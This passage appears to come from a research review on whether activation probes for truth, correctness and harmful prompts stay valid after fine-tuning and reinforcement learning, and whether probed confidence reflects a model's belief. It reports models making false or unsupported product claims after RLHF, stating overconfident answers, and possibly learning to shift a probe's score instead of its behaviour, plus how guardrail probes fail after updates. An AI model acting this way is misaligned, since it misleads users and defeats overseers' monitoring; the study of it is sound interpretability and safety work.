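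So a refit probe can be perfect even when its direction has turned a long way. Whether a frozen probe, which keeps the old direction, would still work depends on how far apart the groups are. After a turn of 63 degrees, 45 per cent of the gap between the groups' averages remains along the old direction. If the full gap were 8 standard deviations and the spread were the same in every direction, the frozen probe's AUROC would still be 0.995. With a gap of 4 standard deviations, it would fall from 0.998 to 0.90.

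A classifier that used only word frequencies could tell the two groups in this experiment apart with an AUROC of 0.991, so the direction may largely reflect vocabulary. It separates types of question and may have nothing to do with truth or confidence.

At the last layer, the two models' activations for the same prompt had an average cosine similarity of only 0.49, so the whole space had changed about as much as this direction had. That is an unusually large change for reinforcement learning, which by itself left the activations almost unchanged in the checkpoints that Tsatsos found.

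Nabi downloaded a public GRPO model rather than training one, so the comparison isolates GRPO only if that model started from the same weights and had no other training in between. Nabi also describes the starting model as a custom implementation, so some of the difference could come from the software. Running both sets of weights through identical code would rule that out. A fair comparison also needs a baseline for how similar two directions are when they come from the same model but different halves of the questions. If that similarity were only 0.7, part of the apparent change in direction between the two models would be sampling noise.

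Nabi's result is therefore a good reason not to trust refit probes as evidence that a direction is unchanged, but it is a poor estimate of how far GRPO rotates a truth direction. In the Datalog models, the frozen probe's AUROC was high after GRPO, so the old direction still ranked the problems well.

### Supervised fine-tuning and later stages

Shifted cutoffs also occur without reinforcement learning or rewards for false claims. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each cutoff so that about 1 per cent of harmless prompts exceeded it. They then applied the probes and cutoffs unchanged to the next version of each model, across 16 updates.

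The largest change was between Mistral-7B's base and chat versions, where the share of harmless prompts above the cutoff rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. The AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. If the scores follow a bell curve, raising all the scores by 1.3 standard deviations would be enough to increase the share of harmless prompts above the cutoff from 1 to 15 per cent.

In practice, the spread of the scores changed as well as their average. Shire and Kim took the harmless prompts' scores from before each update and rescaled them to the average and standard deviation measured afterwards:

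new score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the average and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the values after it. The rescaled scores reproduced the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5 per cent of 63 test cases, compared with 73 per cent when only the average was corrected. A full account of how training changes a probe's scores therefore needs both a constant shift and a change of scale.

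Two of the model families have public checkpoints between training stages, so the effect of reinforcement learning can be separated from that of earlier training. Laubrock lists the last stage of OLMo 2 7B as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and Tülu 3 ends with the same kind of training. For each stage, Shire and Kim fitted the probe on the checkpoint just before it. The table shows the number of harmless prompts that exceeded the cutoff after each stage as a multiple of the number before it.

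| Training step | False alarms, after ÷ before | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B: base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.87 | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| OLMo 2 7B: supervised fine-tuning to DPO | 1.05 | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| OLMo 2 7B: DPO to RLVR | 1.06 | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Tülu 3 8B: supervised fine-tuning to DPO | 0.78 | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| Tülu 3 8B: DPO to RLVR | 0.91 | 0.987 | 0.987 |

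Supervised fine-tuning had by far the largest effect. It was equivalent to raising the average by about 0.76 standard deviations with nothing else changed, compared with 0.02 for RLVR in OLMo 2. But the input also changed from plain text to a chat template at the fine-tuning step, so some of that shift may come from the format.

Shire and Kim also describe unpublished work by others, who applied frozen probes at all three training stages of OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3-4B. In that work, most of the gap between frozen and refit probes had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning.

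RLVR can leave an existing probe almost unchanged, at least when the reward has little to do with what the probe measures. These models were rewarded for tasks such as maths, so a probe for harmful requests might not detect changes in how they handle a calculation. In Datalog, the reward acted directly on the distinction that the probe measured, and the scores changed a lot within 100 steps. The two results suggest that what the reward favours matters more than whether reinforcement learning is used. But neither experiment varied the two factors separately. A truth probe followed through the last training stage of OLMo 2 or Tülu 3 would be a better test.

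*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained new truth probes on the OLMo 3 base model and after each stage of post-training. In both the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions, the probes made fewer errors after every stage than in the base model, however many labelled examples they were trained on. Truth became easier to decode in these models over post-training as a whole, which included reinforcement learning. But because the probes were retrained each time, their lower error doesn't show that the base model's direction or cutoff still worked after post-training.

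### Online reinforcement learning and DPO

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (ICLR 2026) compares the internal effects of two online methods, PPO and GRPO, with those of DPO in several model families on maths problems. It adapts *edge attribution patching*, which estimates how much each connection between parts of a network contributes to the output. The technique uses gradients to approximate the effect of altering each connection, which avoids rerunning the model for each one.

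After PPO or GRPO, activity along the connections was stronger on average and spread over more of them. The researchers measured the spread by entropy. For example, entropy is 0.94 if one of four connections carries 70 per cent of the activity and the others carry 10 per cent each, and 1.39 if all four carry the same amount. After DPO, the changes were much weaker or inconsistent.

Stronger activity could change a probe's scores without any loss of information. If all activations doubled, average scores of +2 for true statements and −2 for false ones would become +4 and −4. The ranking would stay the same and the same cutoff would still work, but the probability that the probe assigns to a typical true statement would rise from 0.88 to 0.98. In the Datalog models, by contrast, the scores moved across the cutoff. However, average activity over a whole network doesn't show how much any particular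 signal changed, and activity along the truth direction might have grown more or less than the rest.

A method can leave most of a network's connections unchanged and still make large changes to a few quantities that matter for the answer, so the comparison also doesn't show that DPO has little effect on confidence. In Huang and colleagues' counts for Tülu 3, DPO added more confident errors than RLVR did. In Shire and Kim's results for Tülu 3, the DPO step moved the probe's scores further than the RLVR step did.

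Other work suggests that online training preserves more of the starting model than supervised fine-tuning does. Bottman and Oblomkov cite an argument by Shenfeld and colleagues that online training forgets less because it stays close to the starting model in KL divergence. They also cite a finding by Shi and colleagues that reinforcement learning preserves the base model's features, whereas supervised fine-tuning adds new ones. This is consistent with the Datalog models, where the ranking survived. But those models' answers to underivable problems reversed almost completely, so they didn't stay close to their starting point in every respect.

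A probe can also lose its value if its score becomes part of the training signal, because the model may then learn to change the score instead of the behaviour. None of the experiments in this section used a probe's score in training.

In both OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, RLVR came last, after supervised fine-tuning and DPO had already changed the model. This makes it hard to attribute a small change to the training method, because any late stage might have little left to change. Laubrock describes two other families that could help. Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before DPO, and one version of OLMo 3 went through reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Applying a frozen truth probe from the OLMo 3 base model to that version would show what reinforcement learning does to the original direction and cutoff when no other training comes first.

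## Can a calibrated chance of being right be read from a tuned model's activations?

The truth probes scored statements that the model had not written, but someone who asks a model a question usually wants to know how likely the model's own answer is to be right. A *correctness probe* estimates this chance from the model's activations while it answers.

To train one, researchers have a model answer thousands of questions, grade the answers, and record the activation h at a chosen layer and token for each. They then fit a logistic regression

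p = σ(w · h + b)

that gives right answers a high p and wrong ones a low p. On the data used for fitting, the average p matches the share of right answers, because the offset b adjusts until it does. On new questions it may not, so researchers test calibration there as well as ranking.

A simple probe is often enough. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of input to such probes on seven datasets. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, few inputs did better than the raw activations, and 128 to 256 graded answers were enough to train a useful probe. On short factual questions, grades from another language model produced better probes than grades based on word overlap with the reference answer.

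### Stated and probed confidence in reasoning models

RLVR normally gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer, so it doesn't directly reward a model for knowing when it is guessing. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tested two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The models answered factual questions and rated their confidence from 1 to 100. The probe used the activation at the last token before the answer.

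Xi and colleagues fitted the probe on 10,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. They tested it on 1,000 other TriviaQA questions and 1,000 from each of three further benchmarks, with ten responses per question. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B.

| Benchmark | Answers right | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
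| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The second model, Ministral-3-8B, gave similar results. On the first three benchmarks, its stated confidence had errors of 0.247, 0.627 and 0.513, compared with 0.023, 0.043 and 0.106 for its probe. For both models, the probe also had a better AUROC and Brier score than the stated confidence on every benchmark.

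The EntityQuestions result is the most impressive. A probe that had learned only how often Qwen gets TriviaQA questions right would have given every answer about 0.73, for an error of 0.46. The actual probe's error was 0.014, so its average estimate must have been within 0.014 of the true rate of 27 per cent. Its Brier score was 0.097, much better than the 0.196 it would have scored by giving every answer 0.27.

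The SimpleQA result is weaker than it looks. So few answers were right that giving every answer a zero chance of being right would have produced an error of 0.066, which is lower than the probe's.

Rescaling the stated confidence worked less well than the probe. Xi and colleagues fitted a rising curve to Qwen's stated numbers on TriviaQA, which cut the error there to 0.013. On the other three benchmarks, the same curve left an average error of 0.274, compared with 0.056 for the probe. The probe also ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.913 on EntityQuestions, compared with 0.812 for the stated numbers.

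The probe also seems to use more than the visible features of a response. Xi and colleagues trained a classifier on the response's length, signs of hesitation, token probabilities and stated confidence. Its error was only 0.042 on TriviaQA but averaged 0.332 on other datasets. The average probability of the answer's tokens had an even higher error, 0.695.

The probe worked best about 60 to 65 per cent of the way through the network, and its results on new benchmarks got worse in layers closer to the output. The signal is thus available well before the readout in either sense. The probe trained on trivia still ranked answers to a set of maths problems usefully, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated, so the signal isn't a universal measure of confidence.

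### Ranking questions and ranking answers

A probe can be calibrated and have a high AUROC without distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. If a probe assigns 0.9 to every answer to the first question and 0.1 to every answer to the second, it is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC over all 20 answers is 0.90. But within each question its AUROC is 0.5, because every answer has the same score.

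Xi and colleagues' probes mainly distinguished questions the model could answer from questions it couldn't. They were weaker at separating correct from incorrect answers to the same question, with an AUROC of only 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral. When several answers were sampled, choosing the one with the highest probe score was right about as often as choosing the most common one.

A probe value of 0.66 is closer to the model's success rate on similar questions than to an assessment of the particular answer. That success rate may be all someone needs to decide whether to look up the answer elsewhere.

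### Training a model to state the probe's estimate

Most users of a model can't see its activations, so Xi and colleagues trained models to state the probe's estimate in their responses. They sampled 20 responses to each TriviaQA training question and replaced every stated confidence with the probe's number. In one response, Qwen named York instead of Glasgow as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The probe gave the response 0.665, so they replaced 85 with 66, both in the reasoning and after the answer.

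Another language model then removed responses whose wording no longer matched the number, such as those with "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35. Xi and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of each model on 10,000 of the remaining responses.

| Model and test questions | Original stated confidence | After training on probe estimates | After training on question averages |
|---|---|---|---|
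| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.178 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| Qwen, other benchmarks | 0.542 | 0.113 | 0.099 |
| Ministral, TriviaQA | 0.247 | 0.029 | 0.031 |
| Ministral, other benchmarks | 0.634 | 0.140 | 0.089 |

The figures are calibration errors. In the last column, each response was assigned the average of the probe's estimates for all responses to the same question. Averaging worked better on new benchmarks, as expected if the probe mainly distinguishes between questions rather than between responses to the same question.

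Nearly all of the improvement came from the new numbers. When Xi and colleagues trained Qwen on the same kind of responses without changing the stated confidence, the error on the other benchmarks was still 0.522. The ranking also improved, and Qwen's average AUROC on those benchmarks rose from 0.715 to 0.783.

A more obvious label is the share of the model's 20 answers that were right. This estimated the model's accuracy on each training question better than the probe's average did, but Qwen trained on it had an error of 0.227 on the other benchmarks. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's estimates are easier to learn because they depend on information already in the activations. The share of right answers also reflects things the activations don't encode, which a model can only memorise question by question.

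Another experiment by Xi and colleagues supports this explanation. Labels that ranked responses as the probe did but used the same range of values as the shares gave an error of 0.145. Labels that ranked responses as the shares did but used the probe's range of values gave an error of 0.233, so most of the advantage came from the probe's ranking.

Fel and colleagues, cited by Bottman and Oblomkov, found that a probe fitted before training stays largely reliable even when training uses its score, as long as no gradient passes through the probe. Xi and colleagues' method meets that condition because the probe only supplied labels in advance.

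The base models learned to state these estimates, but this doesn't show that they had the same signal beforehand, because they could have acquired it from the 10,000 examples.

### Errors that confidence probes miss

Xi and colleagues also tested Qwen on multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe still gave that answer an average score of 0.67. The probe therefore scored firmly held misconceptions much like knowledge.

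Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, found a similar weakness in maths. They trained a confidence probe on long solutions by two Qwen3 models, with four and eight billion parameters. To find out how each wrong solution had failed, they cut it off at various points and had the model continue from there up to 16 times.

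Some problems were too hard for the model from the start, so almost no continuation succeeded. In *near misses*, the right answer remained reachable to the end, and another attempt might have found it. In the remaining cases, a single step, such as a sign error, made the right answer practically unreachable.

At the end of the solution, the larger model's probe estimated at least a 0.5 chance of being right for 81 per cent of the solutions ruined by a single step and 47 per cent of the near misses. For problems beyond the model's ability, the share was within two percentage points of 81. Adjusting for problem difficulty, length and two other variables reduced the gap between single-step failures and near misses from 34 to 12.5 points.

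The probe was well calibrated overall, but a well-calibrated probe can still miss most errors. Suppose it gives a score of 0.9 to 900 solutions, of which 810 are right, and 0.4 to another 100, of which 40 are right. Both scores match the actual success rates, yet 90 of the 150 wrong solutions, or 60 per cent, have a score of 0.9.

Subhnil and colleagues trained a second probe on the same activations, with labels based partly on how often continuations of wrong solutions succeeded. The pattern reversed, with the chance that a random single-step failure scored higher than a random near miss falling from 0.76 with the first probe to 0.40 with the second. The activations therefore contained information about the type of failure that the first probe hadn't used in this way. The probes also differed in design, so the new labels may not be the only cause of the reversal.

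It is less clear how much the first probe gained from using activations rather than the text alone. Its AUROC for distinguishing right from wrong solutions was 0.81 in both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger.

### Unanswerable questions before and after fine-tuning

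Xi et al. and Subhnil et al. fitted their probes only on post-trained models, so their results show what a probe can read from a tuned model, but not whether training preserved, weakened or created the signal.

*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a Llama model before and after supervised fine-tuning on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. As mentioned earlier, this fine-tuning damaged the model's ability to say "I don't know". Yet probes fitted on the fine-tuned model separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a high AUROC at every layer. Probes fitted on the original model also kept a high AUROC when applied unchanged to the fine-tuned model.

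The signal therefore passed the tests of separability and direction. The starting model, called the base in the paper, was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the result applies to further training of a chat model, not to the training that turns a pretrained model into a chat model.

The probes also measured something simpler than the model's chance of being right. Many unanswerable questions in the test set, FalseQA, rest on a false premise, as in "Which of the Sun's moons is the largest?" A probe can detect an odd premise without measuring how well the model knows the answer to an ordinary question. Shi and colleagues did not report the probes' calibration error, so it isn't known whether their probabilities would have stayed calibrated.

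Shi and colleagues report that the model's honesty about unanswerable questions largely returned after 60 steps of training on examples that included "I don't know", which they offer as further evidence that it still recognised such questions. But their main results suggest that this kind of training mostly made the model refuse more often. It raised the F1 score on FalseQA from 56.5 to 68.6 per cent. This score combines the share of unanswerable questions the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are justified, so if half the questions are unanswerable, a model that refused all of them, answerable or not, would score about 67 per cent. The difference between the refusal rates for unanswerable and answerable questions fell slightly, from 23.3 to 20.9 percentage points.

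Their repair method gives better evidence that the distinction was still present after fine-tuning. It restored selected neurons, about a fifth of the parameters, to their values before fine-tuning and then made a small correction. Averaged over five test sets, the difference in refusal rates rose from 31 to 43 points, compared with 36 when the neurons were chosen at random. But on FalseQA, which supplied the questions for the probes, the difference fell to 17.6 points.

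### Changed text and changed weights

Reinforcement learning changes both a model's weights and the reasoning it writes. A frozen probe applied just before the answer can therefore fail because the model represents the same text differently, because the text is different, or for both reasons. Different text wasn't a problem in the Datalog experiment, where the probe used only the prompt. Shrivastava and Holtzman likewise gave the base and chat models the same short prompt about each person or place.

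With the model's weights unchanged, Srey and colleagues' probes ranked answers less well on a new dataset than on the one they were trained on, and worse still when the format changed, for example from short answers to multiple choice. Asking a model for a one-sentence explanation also tended to lower the probes' AUROC, although the model's answers were no less accurate. Training that changes how much a model writes before answering could harm a frozen probe in the same way.

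The raw activations lost much of their advantage on new datasets, where performance dropped less with simpler inputs, such as the ten highest token probabilities. More complex probes generally did worse than linear ones, probably because they had learned patterns specific to the training data.

In *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation Under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds of change. They compared Qwen2.5-3B before and after *agentic* reinforcement learning, which here taught the model to search for information in several steps before answering. They fitted confidence estimators on the earlier model's *trajectories* (its reasoning, searches and answers), then applied the estimators to the trained model's trajectories. The table gives the AUROC on a set of factual questions.

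| Estimator | Main input | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPS | How activations respond to small disturbances | 0.745 | 0.491 |
| MICE, random forest | Logit-lens predictions at different layers | 0.773 | 0.559 |
| MICE, logistic regression | Logit-lens predictions at different layers | 0.741 | 0.567 |
| HTC | Structure of the trajectory | 0.765 | 0.675 |
| DACA | Agreement between the earlier and trained models | 0.659 | 0.656 |
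| P(Sufficient) | Whether the model has enough information to answer | 0.627 | 0.689 |

The estimators that depended most on the model's internals degraded the most, and calibration also worsened. On TriviaQA, CCPS's calibration error rose from 0.022 to 0.405, and its AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.420, which is worse than chance.

To find the cause, Ren and colleagues first gave both models the same search results. The reported AUROCs are the same to three decimal places with and without this control, so the original comparison may already have included it. They then kept only questions to which both models gave the same answer. On these questions, the loss of AUROC was 0.110 for MICE with logistic regression, 0.087 for MICE with a random forest and 0.133 for CCPS.

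Finally, Ren and colleagues replaced the trained model's reasoning with the earlier model's. This recovered 45 and 52 per cent of the remaining loss for the two versions of MICE and 11 per cent for CCPS. They emphasise this recovery as evidence that the changed reasoning matters.

Only part of the loss was recovered, so the trained model presumably processed the earlier model's reasoning. If the earlier model had processed it, nothing would have differed from the original test and the whole loss would have disappeared. If so, the changed weights account for about half of the remaining loss for MICE and nearly nine tenths for CCPS, and training had changed both the text and the way the model represented it.

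Ren and colleagues also plotted activations from the two models and found that they occupied different regions, but that alone is little evidence about confidence. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes probes that could distinguish the activations of models trained to give wrong answers from those of honest ones. Fine-tuning on unrelated data also produced a fairly strong linear difference, and the probe's direction didn't carry over to paraphrases of the same questions. Some of the difference between two models may therefore be an effect of any training.

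The size of the failure also depends on the model. After reinforcement learning, CCPS had an AUROC below 0.5 on four datasets with the Qwen model, but between 0.65 and 0.71 on the same four when Ren and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Llama chat model.

Ren and colleagues don't report results for the older estimators refitted on the trained Qwen model, so its activations might still separate right from wrong answers along new directions, as those of Nabi's model did for types of question. The Qwen model's outputs did retain some information about correctness. Ren and colleagues held the reasoning fixed, sampled five short answers and measured how well they agreed. The average of three agreement measures had an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 both before and after training.

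They used this agreement to adjust a new estimator to the trained model without any graded answers. The adjustment raised the estimator's average AUROC over four datasets from 0.704 to 0.721. A logistic regression on the agreement measures alone reached 0.680, so activations and search statistics added only a little to the information in five sampled answers.

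## Is the number a probe reports the model's own credence?

Qwen stated a confidence of 85 out of 100 in its wrong answer about the European City of Culture, but Xi and colleagues' probe gave that answer a probability of 0.665. One possible explanation is that Qwen's *credence*, the philosophers' term for a degree of belief between 0 and 1, was 0.665, and that training led it to state 85.

The case that a model has a credence beneath its output rests mainly on two experiments. In Bottman and Oblomkov's logic problems, the signal was present before the reward was introduced and remained afterward. Du and colleagues changed chat models' answers by steering them along the base model's truth direction. A signal with all these properties would resemble an opinion that a person holds privately while telling others what they want to hear.

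But the evidence so far comes from different signals in different models. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't steer their models, and Du and colleagues studied models trained with supervised fine-tuning or DPO, not online reinforcement learning. Even a signal that passed every test in one model might not be a belief.

### Four conditions for a belief

Some critics hold that language models can't have beliefs at all because they only predict the next token. Levinstein and Herrmann reply in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that a system's training goal doesn't determine how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected people for reproduction, for example, and they came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. By the same argument, a model rewarded for pleasing raters might still track the truth, though whether it does is an empirical question.

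The same two philosophers later proposed what to look for. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the values decoded from it are mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer.
- *Coherence*: the values roughly obey the laws of logic and probability, stay the same when a sentence is reworded, and extend to combinations such as "A and B".
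- *Uniformity*: one method of decoding works across subjects. A direction that reverses its meaning between geography and medicine would fail.
- *Use*: the model relies on the representation, as one relies on a belief, to work out what to say.

Accuracy is not enough to show that a probe reports the model's credence, because researchers can only label settled facts, and the true statements among those are also widely believed and easy to verify online. A probe that tracked whether a statement is both true and widely believed could also be coherent, since the probability that it is both and the probability that it isn't always add up to 1. Whether the model uses the number as a belief is hard to test on its own, because a belief's effect depends on the model's aims, and a model that tries to deceive relies on accurate beliefs as much as an honest one does.

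The truth direction in chat models does well on accuracy for simple facts, and steering provides some evidence that the models use it. Results on coherence are mixed, because Poulis and colleagues' probes ranked negated statements backwards in the early layers. The direction does worst on uniformity. Probes trained on facts were poor at detecting sycophantic answers, and Lampinen and colleagues' probe reversed its ranking on some topics during a conversation.

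None of the four conditions requires a representation to stay the same during training, and Herrmann and Levinstein are reluctant to add such a condition for a model whose weights are changing. A frozen probe therefore doesn't test whether a tuned model meets their conditions. The model could have a credence that meets them along a new direction, which the old probe would miss. It could also keep the old direction as a leftover that no longer affects anything.

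### Whose calibration is it?

A correctness probe can be well calibrated even if the model has no calibrated credence. As with the logarithmic reward described earlier, the probe's training loss is lowest when its probability matches the true frequency, so the probe learns how often statements with similar activations are true. Its training doesn't depend on the model's own credence in those statements.

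Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the difference with a forecaster who relies on his uncle's stock tips. The uncle is always wrong, so the forecaster reverses every tip and does very well. All the information in the forecasts comes from the uncle, but they aren't the uncle's opinions, and the uncle still buys stocks based on what he believes.

A probe that gets better at predicting the truth can also hide more of a model's false beliefs when those beliefs are popular misconceptions. Suppose a model's activations record both how strongly it favours a statement and whether the statement sounds like folk wisdom. The model favours 100 such sayings and repeats them to users, but only 10 are true. A probe that uses both features can learn to give each of these sayings a probability of 0.1. Those probabilities would be perfectly calibrated, but nearly the opposite of what the model acts on.

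Real probes don't seem to correct the model this thoroughly. Xi and colleagues' probe gave Qwen's consistent mistakes a score of 0.67. A probe that had learned to reverse misconceptions would have scored them much lower, so this one may track something closer to the model's own leaning. But if it reflects only the model's success rate on similar questions, its score is not the model's credence in the particular answer.

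A researcher could avoid the problem by training the probe only on questions to which the model surely knows the answer, because the label then matches both the truth and the model's belief. But these questions provide little information about intermediate degrees of belief. If one direction perfectly separates the true statements from the false ones, logistic regression can always lower its loss by making the weights larger, which moves every probability closer to 0 or 1. Only a penalty on large weights, or the end of training, stops this. Whether an uncertain statement gets a probability of 0.6 or 0.9 therefore depends partly on the penalty the researcher chose.

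Doing without truth labels doesn't recover the scale either. Burns and colleagues' *contrast-consistent search* trains a probe on pairs made up of a statement and its negation. If the probe gives them the probabilities p₊ and p₋, the loss is

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss of 0.0001. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the method therefore turns any slight leaning into near certainty. At best, it can show which of two statements a model believes. When they tried the method on LLaMA 30B with simple facts, its accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent, mostly because the probes had learned to recognise the word "not".

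### Information that the model may not use

A probe can also find information that doesn't affect what the model does. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that this is true of the information a model carries about its own mistakes. They had Qwen2.5-3B write out solutions to maths problems and trained a linear probe on the activation at the end of each solution. On 200 new problems, the probe separated wrong solutions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. That stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

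On another set of 89 problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.80. A probe applied after only the first step of the solution reached 0.79, while a classifier that used the words of that step reached 0.59.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to make the model more accurate. In one experiment, they changed the activation h along the probe's direction w, scaled to length 1:

h′ = h − α · (h · w) · w

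Across the values of α tested, the accuracy of two Qwen models changed by between −6 and +4 percentage points. Another experiment mixed activations from a correct solution into the model's own activations while it wrote a new one. When the two were mixed in equal parts, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 65 per cent to zero. The paper concludes that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

The experiments don't establish this. Mixing activations from two different solutions made the output incoherent, which would happen whether or not the model uses the error signal. The steering formula also doesn't push every solution towards "right", because it deletes the component along w at α = 1 and reverses its sign at α = 2. If right and wrong solutions lie on opposite sides of zero, the reversal makes the right ones look wrong. Accuracy even rose from 33 to 47 per cent in one version of the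 test on the larger model, but all the scores in that version are multiples of 1/15, so the gain may be only two problems.

Accuracy is also the wrong measure of whether a model uses its error signal as a credence, because doubting an answer doesn't correct it. A student who doubts her answer to a sum might check her working or refuse to bet on the result, but the answer could still be wrong. To test whether the model uses the signal this way, researchers would have to push activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model states lower confidence or says "I don't know" more often. The circuit for stated confidence that Zhao and colleagues found would be a good place to look for a connection to the error signal.

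The probe's signal may also reflect the problem more than the particular solution. When Yuan and colleagues used the probe to choose the best of 12 solutions by the smaller model, 62 per cent of the choices were right, compared with 56 per cent for a random choice and 75 per cent for the most common answer. Among solutions to the same problem, the wrong ones scored 0.55 standard deviations higher. If the scores follow bell curves, that difference corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, the same as Xi and colleagues found within questions for their Qwen model. If the probe measured the model's credence in a particular answer, it should be better at distinguishing that answer from its rivals.

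Yuan and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.85 for a 7-billion-parameter model that was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it learned from R1's written reasoning, though they describe it as trained with reinforcement learning. On the 14 problems where the model produced both right and wrong solutions, the wrong ones scored slightly lower than the right ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

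For simple facts, the objection that a probe may read information the model doesn't use is weaker, because steering along the truth direction changed the model's answers. No one has yet run the corresponding experiment on a model's confidence in its own work.

### Truth or familiar wording?

A belief shouldn't depend on a sentence's wording, but a probe's output can. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA 30B with statements about six subjects and tested them on a seventh, scientific facts. At the last layer, the probes were right 82.6 per cent of the time. On negated scientific statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right 40.8 per cent of the time.

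A probe that ignored the word "not" would be right about 17 per cent of the time on the negated statements, so these probes responded to it, but far too little. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original facts to the training data, along with negated statements about companies, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 52.6 per cent.

The probe may fail because it learned a feature that usually goes with truth, or because the model has no stable representation of truth to find. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tried to separate these explanations. They altered the statements by adding typos and stray punctuation, negating them, changing the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, and translating them into French and Spanish. They then trained and tested new probes on each altered version. If a new probe also fails, the feature the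 old probe learned can't be the reason.

They measured how unusual each version was by its *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 20 means the tokens had a typical probability of one in 20. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes began with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements and got steadily worse as perplexity rose. The same happened with harder questions, in most of the other models, and with questions the model had answered correctly in their original wording.

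Negation was an exception. A non-linear probe trained on negated statements did as well on them as on the originals. This partly answers Levinstein and Herrmann's finding, since it suggests that the information was present and their probes had missed it. But a separate probe for negated sentences meets neither the coherence condition nor the uniformity condition, which require the same decoding for statements and their negations.

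We would also expect some loss of separability from a reasonable believer, because someone who can't read a city's name through the typos should be less sure whether the city is in France. Translation is a fairer test. It greatly worsened the probes' performance while barely raising the perplexity, but errors by the translation program could have changed the meaning of some statements.

Haller and colleagues also measured the probability the model gave to the answer "true". On the simple statements, this declined more steeply with perplexity than the probes did, so the model's answers were no more stable than its activations. If both change with the wording, the probe may be correctly reflecting that the model has no single credence about the fact, but a different one for each wording.

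### Claims that part from a measured belief

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use the term "machine bullshit" for statements a model makes without regard to whether they are true, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit. Their paper, *Machine Bullshit*, measures this by comparing a model's claims with its beliefs before and after RLHF. In the main experiment, a model acted as a shopping assistant, and a user asked it about a feature they wanted. The model's information about the cheapest product showed that the product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or didn't settle the question. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature.

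| The assistant's information | Claimed the feature, before RLHF | Claimed the feature, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not known | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

RLHF for user satisfaction thus made false or unsupported claims far more common. To see whether the model's beliefs had changed too, Liang and colleagues asked it about the same feature in a multiple-choice question and took the probability p of the first token of its answer as its "internal belief". With y = 1 for a claim that the feature is present and y = 0 otherwise, their *Bullshit Index* is

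1 − |correlation between p and y|

The Bullshit Index is 0 if a model's claims exactly match or exactly reverse its measured beliefs, and 1 if the two are unrelated. After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285 (95 per cent confidence interval, 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly stopped being committed to reporting the truth, rather than become confused about it.

But p is an output probability, and post-training is known to distort those. The index compares two outputs of one model, a short answer to a quiz question and a recommendation to a shopper. The difference between them shows that the model doesn't make the false claims in every format, but it doesn't show what the model represents internally when it produces either output.

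The index also doesn't distinguish indifference from a lower standard of proof. Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a model claims the feature whenever p is above 0.5. The correlation is 0.87, so the index is 0.13. If training lowers the cutoff to 0.05, the correlation falls to 0.38 and the index rises to 0.62, even though p still fully determines whether the model claims the feature.

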